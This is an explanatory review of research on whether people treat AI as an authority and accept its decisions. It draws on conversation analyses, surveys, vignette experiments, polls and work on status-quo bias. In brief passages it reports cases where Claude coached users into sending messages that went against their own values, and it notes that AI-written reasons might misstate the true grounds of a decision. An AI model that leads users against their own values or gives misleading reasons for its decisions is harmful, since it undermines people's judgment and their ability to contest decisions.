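To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but one level on this scale is the difference between "you're the expert on this" and "you know better than me".

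Severe authority projection was rare. It appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations but was much less common than severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at 100 million conversations a day, even one in 10,000 is 10,000 conversations.

Some of the flagged cases were not really deference. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the next most common group, users put themselves above the AI and had it call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the remaining conversations were role play.

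Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, signs of harm became more common as authority projection, or treating the AI as an authority, became more severe. Of the four conditions, authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to these signs. The signs were rare. Users appeared to have acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) and to have adopted false beliefs in about 720 (0.048%). Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. Those who had acted against their values had typically sent a love interest, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These counts miss anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude.

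This link doesn't show that looking up to the AI caused the harm. Someone going through a painful breakup may be more likely both to ask a chatbot what to do and to regret what she sends. Authority projection was also linked to disempowerment potential, but the two definitions overlap. Sharma and colleagues' example of the most severe distortion of value judgments is a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance", which would also be a fair example of authority projection.

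### Approval ratings and the rise over a year

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, but they did not report this result separately for authority projection. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed the beliefs were false.

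Training a chatbot to earn high ratings might teach it to encourage this kind of reliance. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. Selecting the answers that the model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This training signal was therefore less worrying than the raw ratings, but it did little to discourage such answers.

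Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the ratings data also go back further. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, both disempowerment potential and the conditions that may worsen it became more common. The sharpest rise came around June 2025, although the rates stayed below 10%.

Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause, so it does not necessarily show that people are learning to defer. It began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. More people were discussing relationships, health and other personal subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving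 ratings.

Better models could raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential even if nobody's behaviour towards the AI had changed. Suppose 1,000 people leave ratings in a month, 700 to complain about simple errors, and 50 of the 1,000 conversations have disempowerment potential. If the errors halve and 350 complaints disappear, the same 50 conversations make up 7.7% of the remaining 650, up from 5%.

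Sharma and colleagues also argue that deference is not disempowering in itself. Children properly defer to their parents, patients commonly and appropriately treat doctors as authorities, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. On their account, deference does harm when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of the world, or with judgments and actions that don't fit her own values. Someone who follows Claude's advice on everything, and is right that it serves her values, would not count as disempowered.

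### Where people say they would defer

More users might believe that a chatbot outranks them than say so. Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy for *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*. They use "algority" to mean the tendency to give algorithms authority in matters where people might otherwise defer to a human expert.

The survey measured how far people trusted automation, how close to perfect they thought it was, and how much they valued authority and tradition. Respondents then considered a series of situations and answered whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend's directions, whether they would believe a dating app that promised an excellent match, and who should judge them at a job interview, on a mortgage application, or in court after a false accusation.

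Milella and Cabitza report that respondents were fairly open to AI predictions about dating and jobs. In sensitive cases, they tended to prefer a mixed arrangement, such as human judges assisted by an AI. Those who chose a mixed arrangement for a criminal trial trusted automation more than those who wanted only humans did. The published results describe how the answers were related but omit the share of people who chose each one, so they don't show how many would accept an AI judge.

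People who trusted automation more were only slightly more willing to defer. The strongest correlation, between trust and support for replacing experts, was 0.26, so trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in those answers (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Even this link looked uncertain, because when Milella and Cabitza compared more trusting people with less trusting ones, the difference in support for replacing experts was not statistically significant in a standard two-sided test.

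Respondents who cared more about authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge them in court (a correlation of −0.11). Perhaps they respect judges in particular and see no reason to extend that respect to a machine.

Milella and Cabitza recruited the respondents through computer science courses and their contacts, and over 60% were under 26. The researchers collected the answers between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and January 2024. Opinions may have changed a good deal since.

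### From reliance to authority, step by step

The worry that reliance grows into authority combines several claims:

1. People consult AI on many questions.
2. They accept its answers with little checking.
3. Over time they check even less, or lose the skill to check.
4. They come to believe that the AI knows better than they do, even on matters where they have never seen it tested.
5. They come to believe that it has a right to decide.

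In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people consulted an AI during a single session of puzzles and accepted its answers too readily. Shaw and Nave also cite Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which suggests that regular work with AI can make doctors worse at the job without it. If that happens widely, people may be right to believe that the AI's judgment is better than their own, because theirs will have declined.

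Lack and colleagues describe how people's belief in an AI's competence could extend to tasks they haven't tested it on. A doctor who sees a model reliably detect pneumonia on chest scans may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, because a human who can do that can usually diagnose other conditions too. They call this a fallacy of composition. The mistake is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not measure how often people make it.

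The evidence that *use* produces the belief is weak. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may just as easily have raised people's trust. Milella and Cabitza questioned each person once, so they couldn't track whether beliefs changed with use. Sharma and colleagues couldn't track individuals either, because they graded conversations without linking those from the same user, and their year of ratings came from whoever left one each month.

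A better test would follow the same people for months or years. Researchers would randomly give some of them an AI tool, then periodically ask everyone how often they check its answers, how good they think it is, and whether it should have the last word. Shaw and Nave call for long-run research on how trust and surrender change with repeated use. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, but describe them as studies of psychological health and well-being. Neither trial found a clear long-term benefit.

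Such a study might find that deference declines with experience. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the display. Chatbot users could likewise learn where a model tends to go wrong, provided they find out about its mistakes.

There is the least evidence that people believe the AI has a right to decide, because none of these studies measured that belief. The survey's question about a criminal trial comes closest, but someone could prefer an AI judge because she expects a fairer verdict, without thinking she would be obliged to accept whatever it decided. In the severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, a very small number of users wrote as if they owed the AI obedience, and some of them were playing a role.

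### Relying on a better source

If an AI gives better answers than a person can, relying on it seems as sensible as an accountant using a calculator, which nobody thinks of as surrendering anything important. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

The results support this more strongly than the term "surrender" suggests. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would do better than people working alone whenever the advice was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69%. These estimates assume that people would use more reliable advice in the same way,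 but they would probably follow it more often and do better still.

People also don't need to understand how a source works before they rely on it. Lack and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex John London's comparison with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Good trials could justify relying on an AI tool in the same way.

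The comparison with a calculator is weaker in other respects. A calculator does one kind of task and its accuracy hardly varies, while a chatbot may answer one question perfectly and get the next one wrong in the same assured tone. Lack and colleagues think that people can legitimately treat an AI as an authority on a task when they understand well enough what it does and where it fails. In their example, a researcher has a chatbot summarise articles she has chosen. She knows that it will not verify the articles or notice what is missing, and she checks the summary against the originals.

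Many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues also involved questions for which it is hard to say what a better source would be. A user who asks whether to leave her husband is partly asking what she values in a marriage. A chatbot may know more than she does about divorce law, but that doesn't make its values a better guide to her life.

An office can become dependent on AI through reasonable choices. Suppose the benefits office's tool is right on 97% of files and its officials, working alone, are right on 94%. An official who accepts the tool's answers without reading them will make fewer mistakes and get through more claims. If all her colleagues do the same, the office has reached stage 3.

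## Do people accept an AI that decides instead of advising?

An official at stage 2 of the benefits office can ignore the AI's recommendation, but a claimant at stage 4 is bound by its decision unless she wins an appeal. Researchers have described arrangements like these to thousands of people and asked how fair or legitimate they seem. Participants usually rate an AI lower when it decides alone, in line with the average across many experiments, but they are often content with an arrangement in which a person does fairly little. Opinion polls seem to contradict each other, partly because one is about whether AI could decide better than politicians and another is about whether it is developing too fast, and neither covers who should decide.

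### Rating made-up decisions

In a vignette experiment, researchers write many versions of a vignette, a short description of an invented case, changing features such as who decides, what data they use and how often they are wrong. Each participant reads and rates one or more versions picked at random, so a clear difference between the average ratings of two versions must come from the feature that differs.

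Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, used this method to study public decisions in the United States. They had 294 people rate decisions by a computer program and 305 others rate decisions by groups of people, all recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant read 30 vignettes about which potholes to fix, how to share out school funds, where to send police patrols, which health services a patient should get, or whom to release on parole.

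In a typical vignette, a program works out what care a patient needs, using information that a state board has collected. It wrongly denies care 10% of the time, and the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision. Participants then moved a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate".

Errors greatly reduced the program's average rating, from 17.74 when it was wrong 10% of the time to −25.61 when it was wrong half the time. With other features held constant, each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the program's rating by 10.80 points and the rating of human decision-makers by 14.84. But in Dietvorst's experiments, people forgave human errors more readily than a model's. One possible reason is that Dietvorst's participants saw individual forecasts go wrong, while Waldman and Martin's read an error rate.

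The stakes also mattered. Participants judged decisions about parole and health care more harshly than decisions about potholes, whether a person or the program made them. The program's average rating was 1.88 for potholes and −13.49 for parole. From potholes to health care, ratings fell almost as much for human decision-makers (12.02 points) as for the program (13.29). Much of what looks like resistance to AI in important matters may be a higher standard that people apply to anyone who decides them.

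### Who has a say, how the decision is made and what it achieves

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process is fair, open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the decisions achieve what people want. A claimant might think the benefits office's AI is quick and accurate but still object that nobody like her had a say in its rules.

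One of the experiments that Waldman and Martin set out to extend applied this division to the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel read about 250 words on how the EU divides its money. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided, and in the third politicians passed a budget the AI had suggested. Participants answered on five-point scales.

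The AI deciding alone scored lowest on every measure. Compared with the politicians, it scored 0.49 points lower on whether citizens had a say, 0.35 lower on whether the process was fair and appropriate, and 0.22 lower on whether the budget would reach the EU's goals. The last finding surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the AI would beat the politicians on results even if it lost on everything else. Participants had even read in the vignette that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results.

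The politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on whether citizens had a say. People who feel that their representatives ignore them may still expect to have even less say if a machine decides.

When politicians passed the AI's suggestion, the ratings for process and results were statistically indistinguishable from those for politicians deciding alone. Only the rating for how much say citizens had was lower, by 0.26 points. A parliament that approved an AI's budget every year might therefore lose little public support, even if it never changed a line. The experiment did not test this, because the vignette did not specify how closely the politicians would review the suggestion.

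### How much human involvement is enough?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, looked at this question more closely, by describing two different levels of human control. Their 1,598 American participants read about police patrols, school admissions and the placement of refugees in towns where they might find work. Each participant saw only one of four arrangements:

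- A person analyses the case and decides.
- A person decides after seeing a computer's assessment and always does her own analysis as well.
- A person has the final say, but the decision usually rests on the computer's assessment alone. She does her own analysis only sometimes.
- A computer decides, and no person can override it.

The second arrangement is close to stage 2 of the benefits office, and the third is close to stage 3. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the second at 5.20 and the third at 4.84, compared with 4.89 for the person alone and 4.64 for the computer alone. They rated the second, in which the human did her share of the work, as the fairest. But they rated the third, in which she mostly passed on the computer's answer, about as fair as a person doing everything, since the difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.

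All four averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants on average rated even the computer alone as more fair than unfair. It scored only slightly lower than the person alone, by 0.25 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.55 points, as the researchers assume in one of their calculations, that gap is an effect size of about −0.16, close to Li and colleagues' average of −0.15.

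Participants also rated how accurate each arrangement would be. They expected the closely involved human to make fewer mistakes with the computer's help, which explained part of that arrangement's high score. Expected accuracy did not explain the low score for the computer alone, which they thought would be about as accurate as a person. They seem to have objected to the absence of a person rather than to the quality of the answers. Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing who people think has the right to decide, though "fair" is a vaguer term.

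A very small human role also helped in Waldman and Martin's experiment. The program averaged 8.94 when the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, −3.86 when it only notified citizens that a program had decided, and −26.39 when it did neither. Human decision-makers averaged −8.72, well below the supervised program, but the vignettes about them didn't mention supervision, so participants were comparing a supervised program with people whom nobody seemed to be checking.

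The vignettes did not say what the overseer could do, so she might have been able to reverse any decision or might only have read a monthly report. Error rates were the same with or without her, so a program could be wrong 30% of the time even with an overseer. Participants still gave her presence a lot of weight, especially for parole, where it was worth about 19 points more than notice alone, compared with about 2 points more for potholes.

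| | People decide alone | People decide with AI's help | AI mostly decides, with some human role | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget: will it reach its goals? (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.29 | – | 3.15 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach: fairness (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Waldman and Martin: legitimacy (−100 to +100) | −8.72 | – | 8.94 | −26.39 |

The gap between the best-rated arrangement and AI alone is about 6% of the scale in the EU experiment, 9% in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's and 18% in Waldman and Martin's. The last gap is probably the largest because participants were told that, when AI decided alone, the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided any oversight, though a real agency would not say this in a letter.

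For the benefits office, this means that most of the public's reservations would appear late. Its officials could stop reading most files, and the public might still rate the office about as fair as before, as long as the office could truthfully say a person had the final word. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants each saw only one arrangement, so they had nothing to compare it with, and citizens whose office changes slowly are in much the same position.

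### Reasons and appeals

Keeping a person involved costs money, and offices adopt AI partly to save it. Giving reasons for a decision is cheaper, particularly if a language model writes them. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how much reasons help, using a survey of 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who had asked to move closer to his sister, a mother looking for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme, and then saw the official notice each received.

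Half the participants saw a notice signed by an official, and the other half saw an unsigned one stating that the decision was entirely automated. The researchers also varied the explanation. Some notices had none, some mentioned only "applicable regulations", some gave the general rule, and some explained how the rule applied to the person's case. For example, the mother might learn that the centres she had picked were full, or that she could have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

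When no reasons were given, the automated decisions scored 0.58 points lower for fairness than the human ones on a 1-to-7 scale. Reasons specific to the case shrank the gap to about 0.2, and for the asylum seeker and the student it was no longer statistically significant. Reasons also improved the ratings of human decisions, but by less than those of automated ones.

An automated refusal that came with an explanation of its cause also rated higher than an unexplained human one. In the researchers' statistical model, explaining the cause raised the rating of any decision by 0.82 points and that of an automated decision by a further 0.39, for a total of 1.21. Automation itself lowered the rating by 0.58 points, which leaves the explained automated decision 0.63 points ahead.

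Even the uninformative phrase "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so a fluent paragraph that misstates the real grounds for a decision might raise them more. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves and used the same ones for people and machines, so their experiment shows how people respond to good reasons, but not that an AI system would give the true ones. Lack and colleagues also raise this doubt about the reasoning that chatbots display.

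Appeals help too, but less than the most striking figures suggest. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each about decisions by companies: which adverts and songs people see, which videos a platform removes, who gets a job and which claims an insurer pays. When the vignette gave only the decision and a bad outcome, the average rating was −4.07 on the scale from −100 to +100. When it added that people could appeal to a review board, the average was 17.89. When the outcome was good, the average was 33.23 without the appeal and barely changed with it.

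These two averages come from separate surveys, and the second survey always mentioned some safeguard. There, offering an appeal scored only 8.33 points higher than telling people that a program had made the decision. Some of the rise from −4.07 to 17.89 may therefore come from mentioning any safeguard.

A human overseer made a large difference to how people rated public decisions, but didn't improve ratings of companies' decisions. Ratings with an overseer were no higher than with notice alone in any of the four company surveys that included one, and in one survey they were lower. Perhaps people expect a company's overseer to serve the company. The difference may also arise because the vignettes about public decisions always gave an error rate, so the overseer had something to correct.

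Participants disapproved of decisions that rested partly on race, even when the person got the job or had the insurance claim paid. The average rating in those cases was −34.18, and a right of appeal raised it only to −24.59. People evidently have limits on what they will accept, but they can apply them only if they know what information a system uses. The vignettes told participants this, whereas a rejected applicant would rarely find out.

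### Decisions people don't want

Legitimacy matters most when a decision is unwelcome, because people readily approve of a decision-maker whose decisions they like. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research on courts and the police, which Martin and Waldman discuss, suggests that people will accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. If people came to see an AI as an authority in this sense, trust in it should make decisions they dislike easier to accept.

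In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) tested this for vaccine allocation in Germany between 26 March and 12 April 2021, before COVID-19 vaccines were freely available to the public. They asked 1,602 people how they would feel if various groups were vaccinated first. Teachers averaged 4.31 out of 5 and prisoners 2.09. Participants then read that either an algorithm or Germany's standing commission on vaccination had prioritized one of these two groups.

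Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's legitimacy rating by 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Trust in the decision-maker did not reliably reduce this drop, whether the algorithm or the commission decided, although the researchers had expected it to. On this evidence, neither had the kind of authority that leads people to accept a decision they dislike.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers measured legitimacy. Participants rated whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it. A person who thinks teachers should go first will disagree with a plan that starts with prisoners, yet she may still believe that the commission has the right to draw it up. Her ratings for agreement and satisfaction would still lower the decision's legitimacy score. Most participants also didn't belong to the group that the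 plan moved.

The same people were divided on whether algorithms should have any part in distributing vaccines, with an average of 2.88 out of 5. Those who trusted AI in general were considerably more favourable.

### Choosing an algorithm and then marking it down

*Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) put real money at stake, unlike vignette experiments, where nobody gains or loses anything from the decision. The researchers recruited 212 people, nearly all students, from a research pool at the University of Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens by tossing a coin (luck), counting zeros on a screen (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then put them in pairs and told them that a decision-maker would redistribute the pair's tokens fairly. Each person could ask for either an anonymous human with no stake in the outcome or an algorithm. They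 did this six times with different partners, and if the two disagreed, the choice was made at random.

Participants chose the algorithm over the human decision-maker about 64% of the time. To test whether this was because machines don't play favourites, the researchers gave the human a possible reason to do so. Everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings at the start, and in some sessions the human could see who shared her taste, which often makes people favour their own group. The algorithm's share was nearly the same either way, at 63.3% when nobody could see which painting others had picked and 63.9% when everybody could.

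Afterwards, the players learned how each pair's tokens had been shared out and rated the decisions. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales for both fairness and satisfaction. The statistical model adjusted for how much each player had gained or lost and for whether the decision followed a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort. The algorithm followed no such principle in 13% of its decisions, compared with 3% for humans. Players rated these decisions 1.38 points lower for fairness, whoever had made them.

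The algorithm's decisions were erratic because of how the researchers built it. They asked 506 people how they would divide the tokens and had the algorithm choose among the answers at random, separately for each kind of token. If 76% of those people would have left the effort tokens alone, the algorithm did so with a probability of 76%. It could then follow one idea of fairness for luck and another for talent. A better system would avoid this. Players also knew that the algorithm drew on the views of several hundred people, whereas the human was a single stranger, so some may have chosen the algorithm because it reflected many people's views rather than because it was a machine.

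Chugunova and Luhan then ran further sessions in which players could not choose the decision-maker, and their ratings were no lower than those of players who could. Among players who could choose, getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings. This bears directly on whether authority can feel legitimate before anyone has chosen it. Other experiments have found that people like rules better when they helped choose them, but here the choice seems not to have mattered, and players judged a decision mainly by what it gave them and whether it made sense. The test is weak, though, because players had only a few euros at stake in a single session, and choosing between two decision-makers is not much like voting.

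Other research has found people who prefer the machine. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that American consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of typical situations, largely because of cost, speed and accuracy, and contrasts this with the scepticism of legal scholars. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite several more cases. In one, students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. In another, black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few local officers were black. When people expect the human decision-maker to be biased, they need only think the machine is less bad to prefer it.

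### What the polls found

Polls reach more people than experiments do, but they usually ask about AI in general. Two older polls suggest where opinion started. In a 2018 American survey cited by Martin and Waldman, about two thirds of people thought it unacceptable to use algorithms for hiring or financial scoring. A 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change found that 25% of Europeans would favour letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

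The most widely quoted recent figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs repeated surveys of public views on AI called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives a figure of 58% when the comparison is with "local elected representatives".

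Chance cannot explain a gap of 21 points, since sampling error in a random sample of 1,000 people is only about three points either way. The word "local" may matter, since some people might trust a national parliament more than a town council, or the project may have counted different answers as agreement. The review does not give the survey round, the number of respondents or the exact question behind its figure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. A slight rise followed by a fall of 21 points would be odd, so a change in the question or the way of counting seems more likely than a change of mind. The two figures should not go on the same graph until the wording is clear.

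The participants also differ from the general public. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 67% of those in the ninth round were under 35. The project itself warns against treating the results as a nationally representative poll.

The ninth round also asked people what they would want. Only 3.7% chose to have an AI make community decisions on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues so that they could decide for themselves. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Participants were more open to AI in everyday administration, where 45.4% wanted help from an AI and 27.2% from a human.

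Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, but people were a little less hostile to AI than this suggests, because only 8.4% wanted a *human* to decide for them. Most people disliked handing community decisions to anyone. Of the 12.1% who were willing to, about three in ten chose the AI (3.7 / 12.1), which is not far from the 36.6% who thought that AI could decide better than politicians. However, that group was only about 130 people.

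American polls show much gloomier views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. Our World in Data also reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

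### How the polls can all be right

The surveys covered different populations. AP-NORC questioned American adults, while the Collective Intelligence Project's participants were mostly young internet users from dozens of countries. Even if the 36.6% and 64% figures described the same population, only 0.6% would have to hold both views (36.6 + 64 − 100). If 58% is used instead of 36.6%, at least 22% would.

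A single person can also consistently hold both views, believing that her representatives are so bad that an AI would do better and still wanting AI companies to slow down. The comparison with politicians measures opinions of both AI and politicians. In the ninth round, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Someone who feels that way may rate AI above her representatives without having a high opinion of AI, and her answer might reflect resignation more than approval.

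In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 rounds, participants also trusted their chatbots more than the companies that made them. When asked whom they trusted to act in their interests, they ranked chatbots above religious and community leaders and below only public research institutions and family doctors. People asked how fast AI is developing probably think of the companies and the changes those companies might cause, while people asked about better decisions may think of the helpful chatbot on their own phone.

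Finally, "could decide better" is a statement about ability. Plenty of people think a neighbour could run the town better than the mayor, but would be alarmed if he simply took over. In the ninth round, one of the most widely shared explanations for keeping AI out of decisions was that humans should decide because they have to live with the results. At least 45% of every demographic group the project measured agreed. This objection is about the right to decide, so a more capable AI would not answer it.

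### What ratings cannot show

Most of these experiments were run before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their vignettes describe a computer program that calculates a score. Participants who had never talked with a capable AI may have pictured something like a spreadsheet. Zehnle and colleagues found that views of AI's competence improved after 2020, so the older ratings are a poor guide to current acceptance. The preference for keeping a person involved may last longer, because in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data it did not depend on believing that the machine was less accurate.

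A vignette also draws the reader's attention to who or what made the decision. A claimant who opens a letter from the benefits office is thinking about her rent and may never reach the line at the bottom that mentions an AI. Experiments could therefore exaggerate how reluctant people would be in practice.

They could also understate it, because reading that the wrong prisoner stays in jail 20% of the time is very different from being that prisoner. People's choices can even contradict their opinions, as they did for Chugunova and Luhan's players, who had something to lose.

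Above all, hardly any of these measures capture the belief that one ought to obey, which is part of perceived legitimacy. Experimenters ask participants whether a decision was fair, satisfactory or "legitimate", but never give them an order they would prefer to ignore. A more direct test would give people an unwelcome decision and an easy way to evade it, then compare how many complied when it came from a person or an AI. The ratings also record only participants' own approval and omit what they think everyone else accepts, which had a separate effect in Walker and colleagues' experiments.

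## How does rule that nobody chose come to seem rightful?

Participants in a vignette experiment judge an arrangement they first read about a minute earlier. A claimant whose benefits office has used an AI to decide claims for twenty years may not remember any other system. She might think the AI has a right to decide even if she would have voted against it at the start. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have offered several explanations of how such beliefs form, mostly with kings, laws and office rules in mind.

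### Hume on time and habit

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the view that governments get their authority from the consent of the people they rule. He thought nearly every government on record had begun with conquest or usurpation, "without any pretence of a fair consent". He argued that in the Revolution of 1688, which replaced King James II, a majority of seven hundred people had decided for nearly ten million, though some of his contemporaries regarded the revolution as the nation's choice.

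Hume wrote that people obey a new ruler mostly from fear and necessity, but over time they get used to his family and start to regard them as their lawful princes. They consent because they think the ruler gained his title through long possession, not through their consent. If Hume was right, a poll could find that most people consent to a power even though they never had a choice about it.

Many people obey without ever consenting. Hume thought that most never ask why they obey, any more than they ask about gravity. Those who do ask, he thought, are satisfied once they learn that their ancestors obeyed the same family.

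Hume also described a gentler origin of government than conquest, and it is a better model for a benefits office. He supposed that before there were states, a war chief had to persuade people each time he wanted something done. His interventions were useful, so they became more frequent, and people fell into the habit of going along with them. No one ever agreed to obey him in general. An AI tool that gives one helpful recommendation after another could gain authority in much the same way.

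Hume also thought it mattered that people are born and die one at a time, so that each person arrives among others who already obey, as a new official does when she joins an office. If a whole generation were replaced at once, as happens with silkworms, the newcomers could choose a government for themselves.

Hume drew his evidence from history, and he knew that long and peaceful rule does not always come to seem rightful. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet supporters of the rival house of York seemed to grow more numerous every day. Hume also imagined a usurper who keeps a country perfectly quiet for a dozen years, after which the people joyfully welcome back their old king.

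It is also hard to tell from history how much a government's age contributes to people's acceptance of it. Governments that people never accepted were probably more likely to fall, so those that lasted may have been more acceptable from the beginning. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same thing and changing only how old they believe it is.

### Treating age as a sign of merit

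The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall ran five experiments on whether people prefer things they believe are older, summarised in Newswise's *Longer is better we seem to think so*. In one, participants rated a university's degree requirement more highly the longer they believed it had been in force. In another, they thought better of acupuncture after reading that it had a longer history. A longer history could be a sensible reason to favour a treatment, since a useless one might have died out, but people also found a painting and a live oak more attractive when they believed these were older.

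In the last experiment, people tasted a piece of chocolate and rated it more highly if they thought it had been on sale for longer. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned taste, texture and smell, but nobody mentioned how long the chocolate had been on sale. A survey that asked people why they accept an AI decision-maker might likewise collect sincere answers about speed and accuracy, and miss the effect of how long the AI has been in use.

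The same bias can also favour harmful practices. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, a study of support for vaccine passes, cites research by Crandall and colleagues in which people found torture more justifiable and more effective when they read that it was a long-standing practice.

People may also protect an arrangement they don't particularly like. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 students how much justification a university would need for requiring 32 or 38 credit hours in a student's main subject. Some read that 32 was the existing rule and 38 the proposed change, some read the reverse, and others read about a new programme that had no rule yet. On a nine-point scale, students rated the justification needed at 6.36 for a change, 5.34 for the existing rule and 5.56 for the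 new programme. This suggests that people demand extra justification for change, rather than less for what already exists.

These students did not prefer the existing rule, although the materials came from a 2009 experiment by Eidelman and others on the tendency to think that whatever exists is good. Blanchar and colleagues did find such a preference in their other two experiments, about a city councillor and a law on billboards.

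The billboard experiment shows how a higher bar affects the way people read evidence. In it, 130 students read that their city either banned or allowed billboards, then saw findings in eight categories.

| Findings in the eight categories | Justification for keeping the law (1 to 9) | Justification for changing it (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for keeping, 2 for changing, 2 neutral | 6.23 | 4.19 |
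| 3 for each, 2 neutral | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| 2 for keeping, 4 for changing, 2 neutral | 4.89 | 5.28 |

The gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. When the findings favoured change by two to one, students thought the two options were about equally justified.

Across seven samples totaling 535 people, the bar for change was higher by an average of 0.69 standard deviations. The effect is fairly large and consistent, but a single team collected all the data, and the participants in the three main samples were all students.

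*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) concludes that how much people favour a practice for being old depends on how much they resist change. It reports that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people's tendency to equate age with goodness predicted how legitimate they thought social inequality was. This is one of the few results in this research about legitimacy rather than liking, but it is only a correlation, and a generally conservative outlook could produce both attitudes.

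For technology, the evidence is weaker. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) told people about aerogel, a real but little-known material, and said it was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born. People thought aerogel had been better for society when they believed it was older than they were. In three further studies, attitudes to a wide range of technologies depended strongly on how old people were when each one appeared. If AI follows this pattern, people who cannot remember life without AI decision-makers will think better of them than their parents do.

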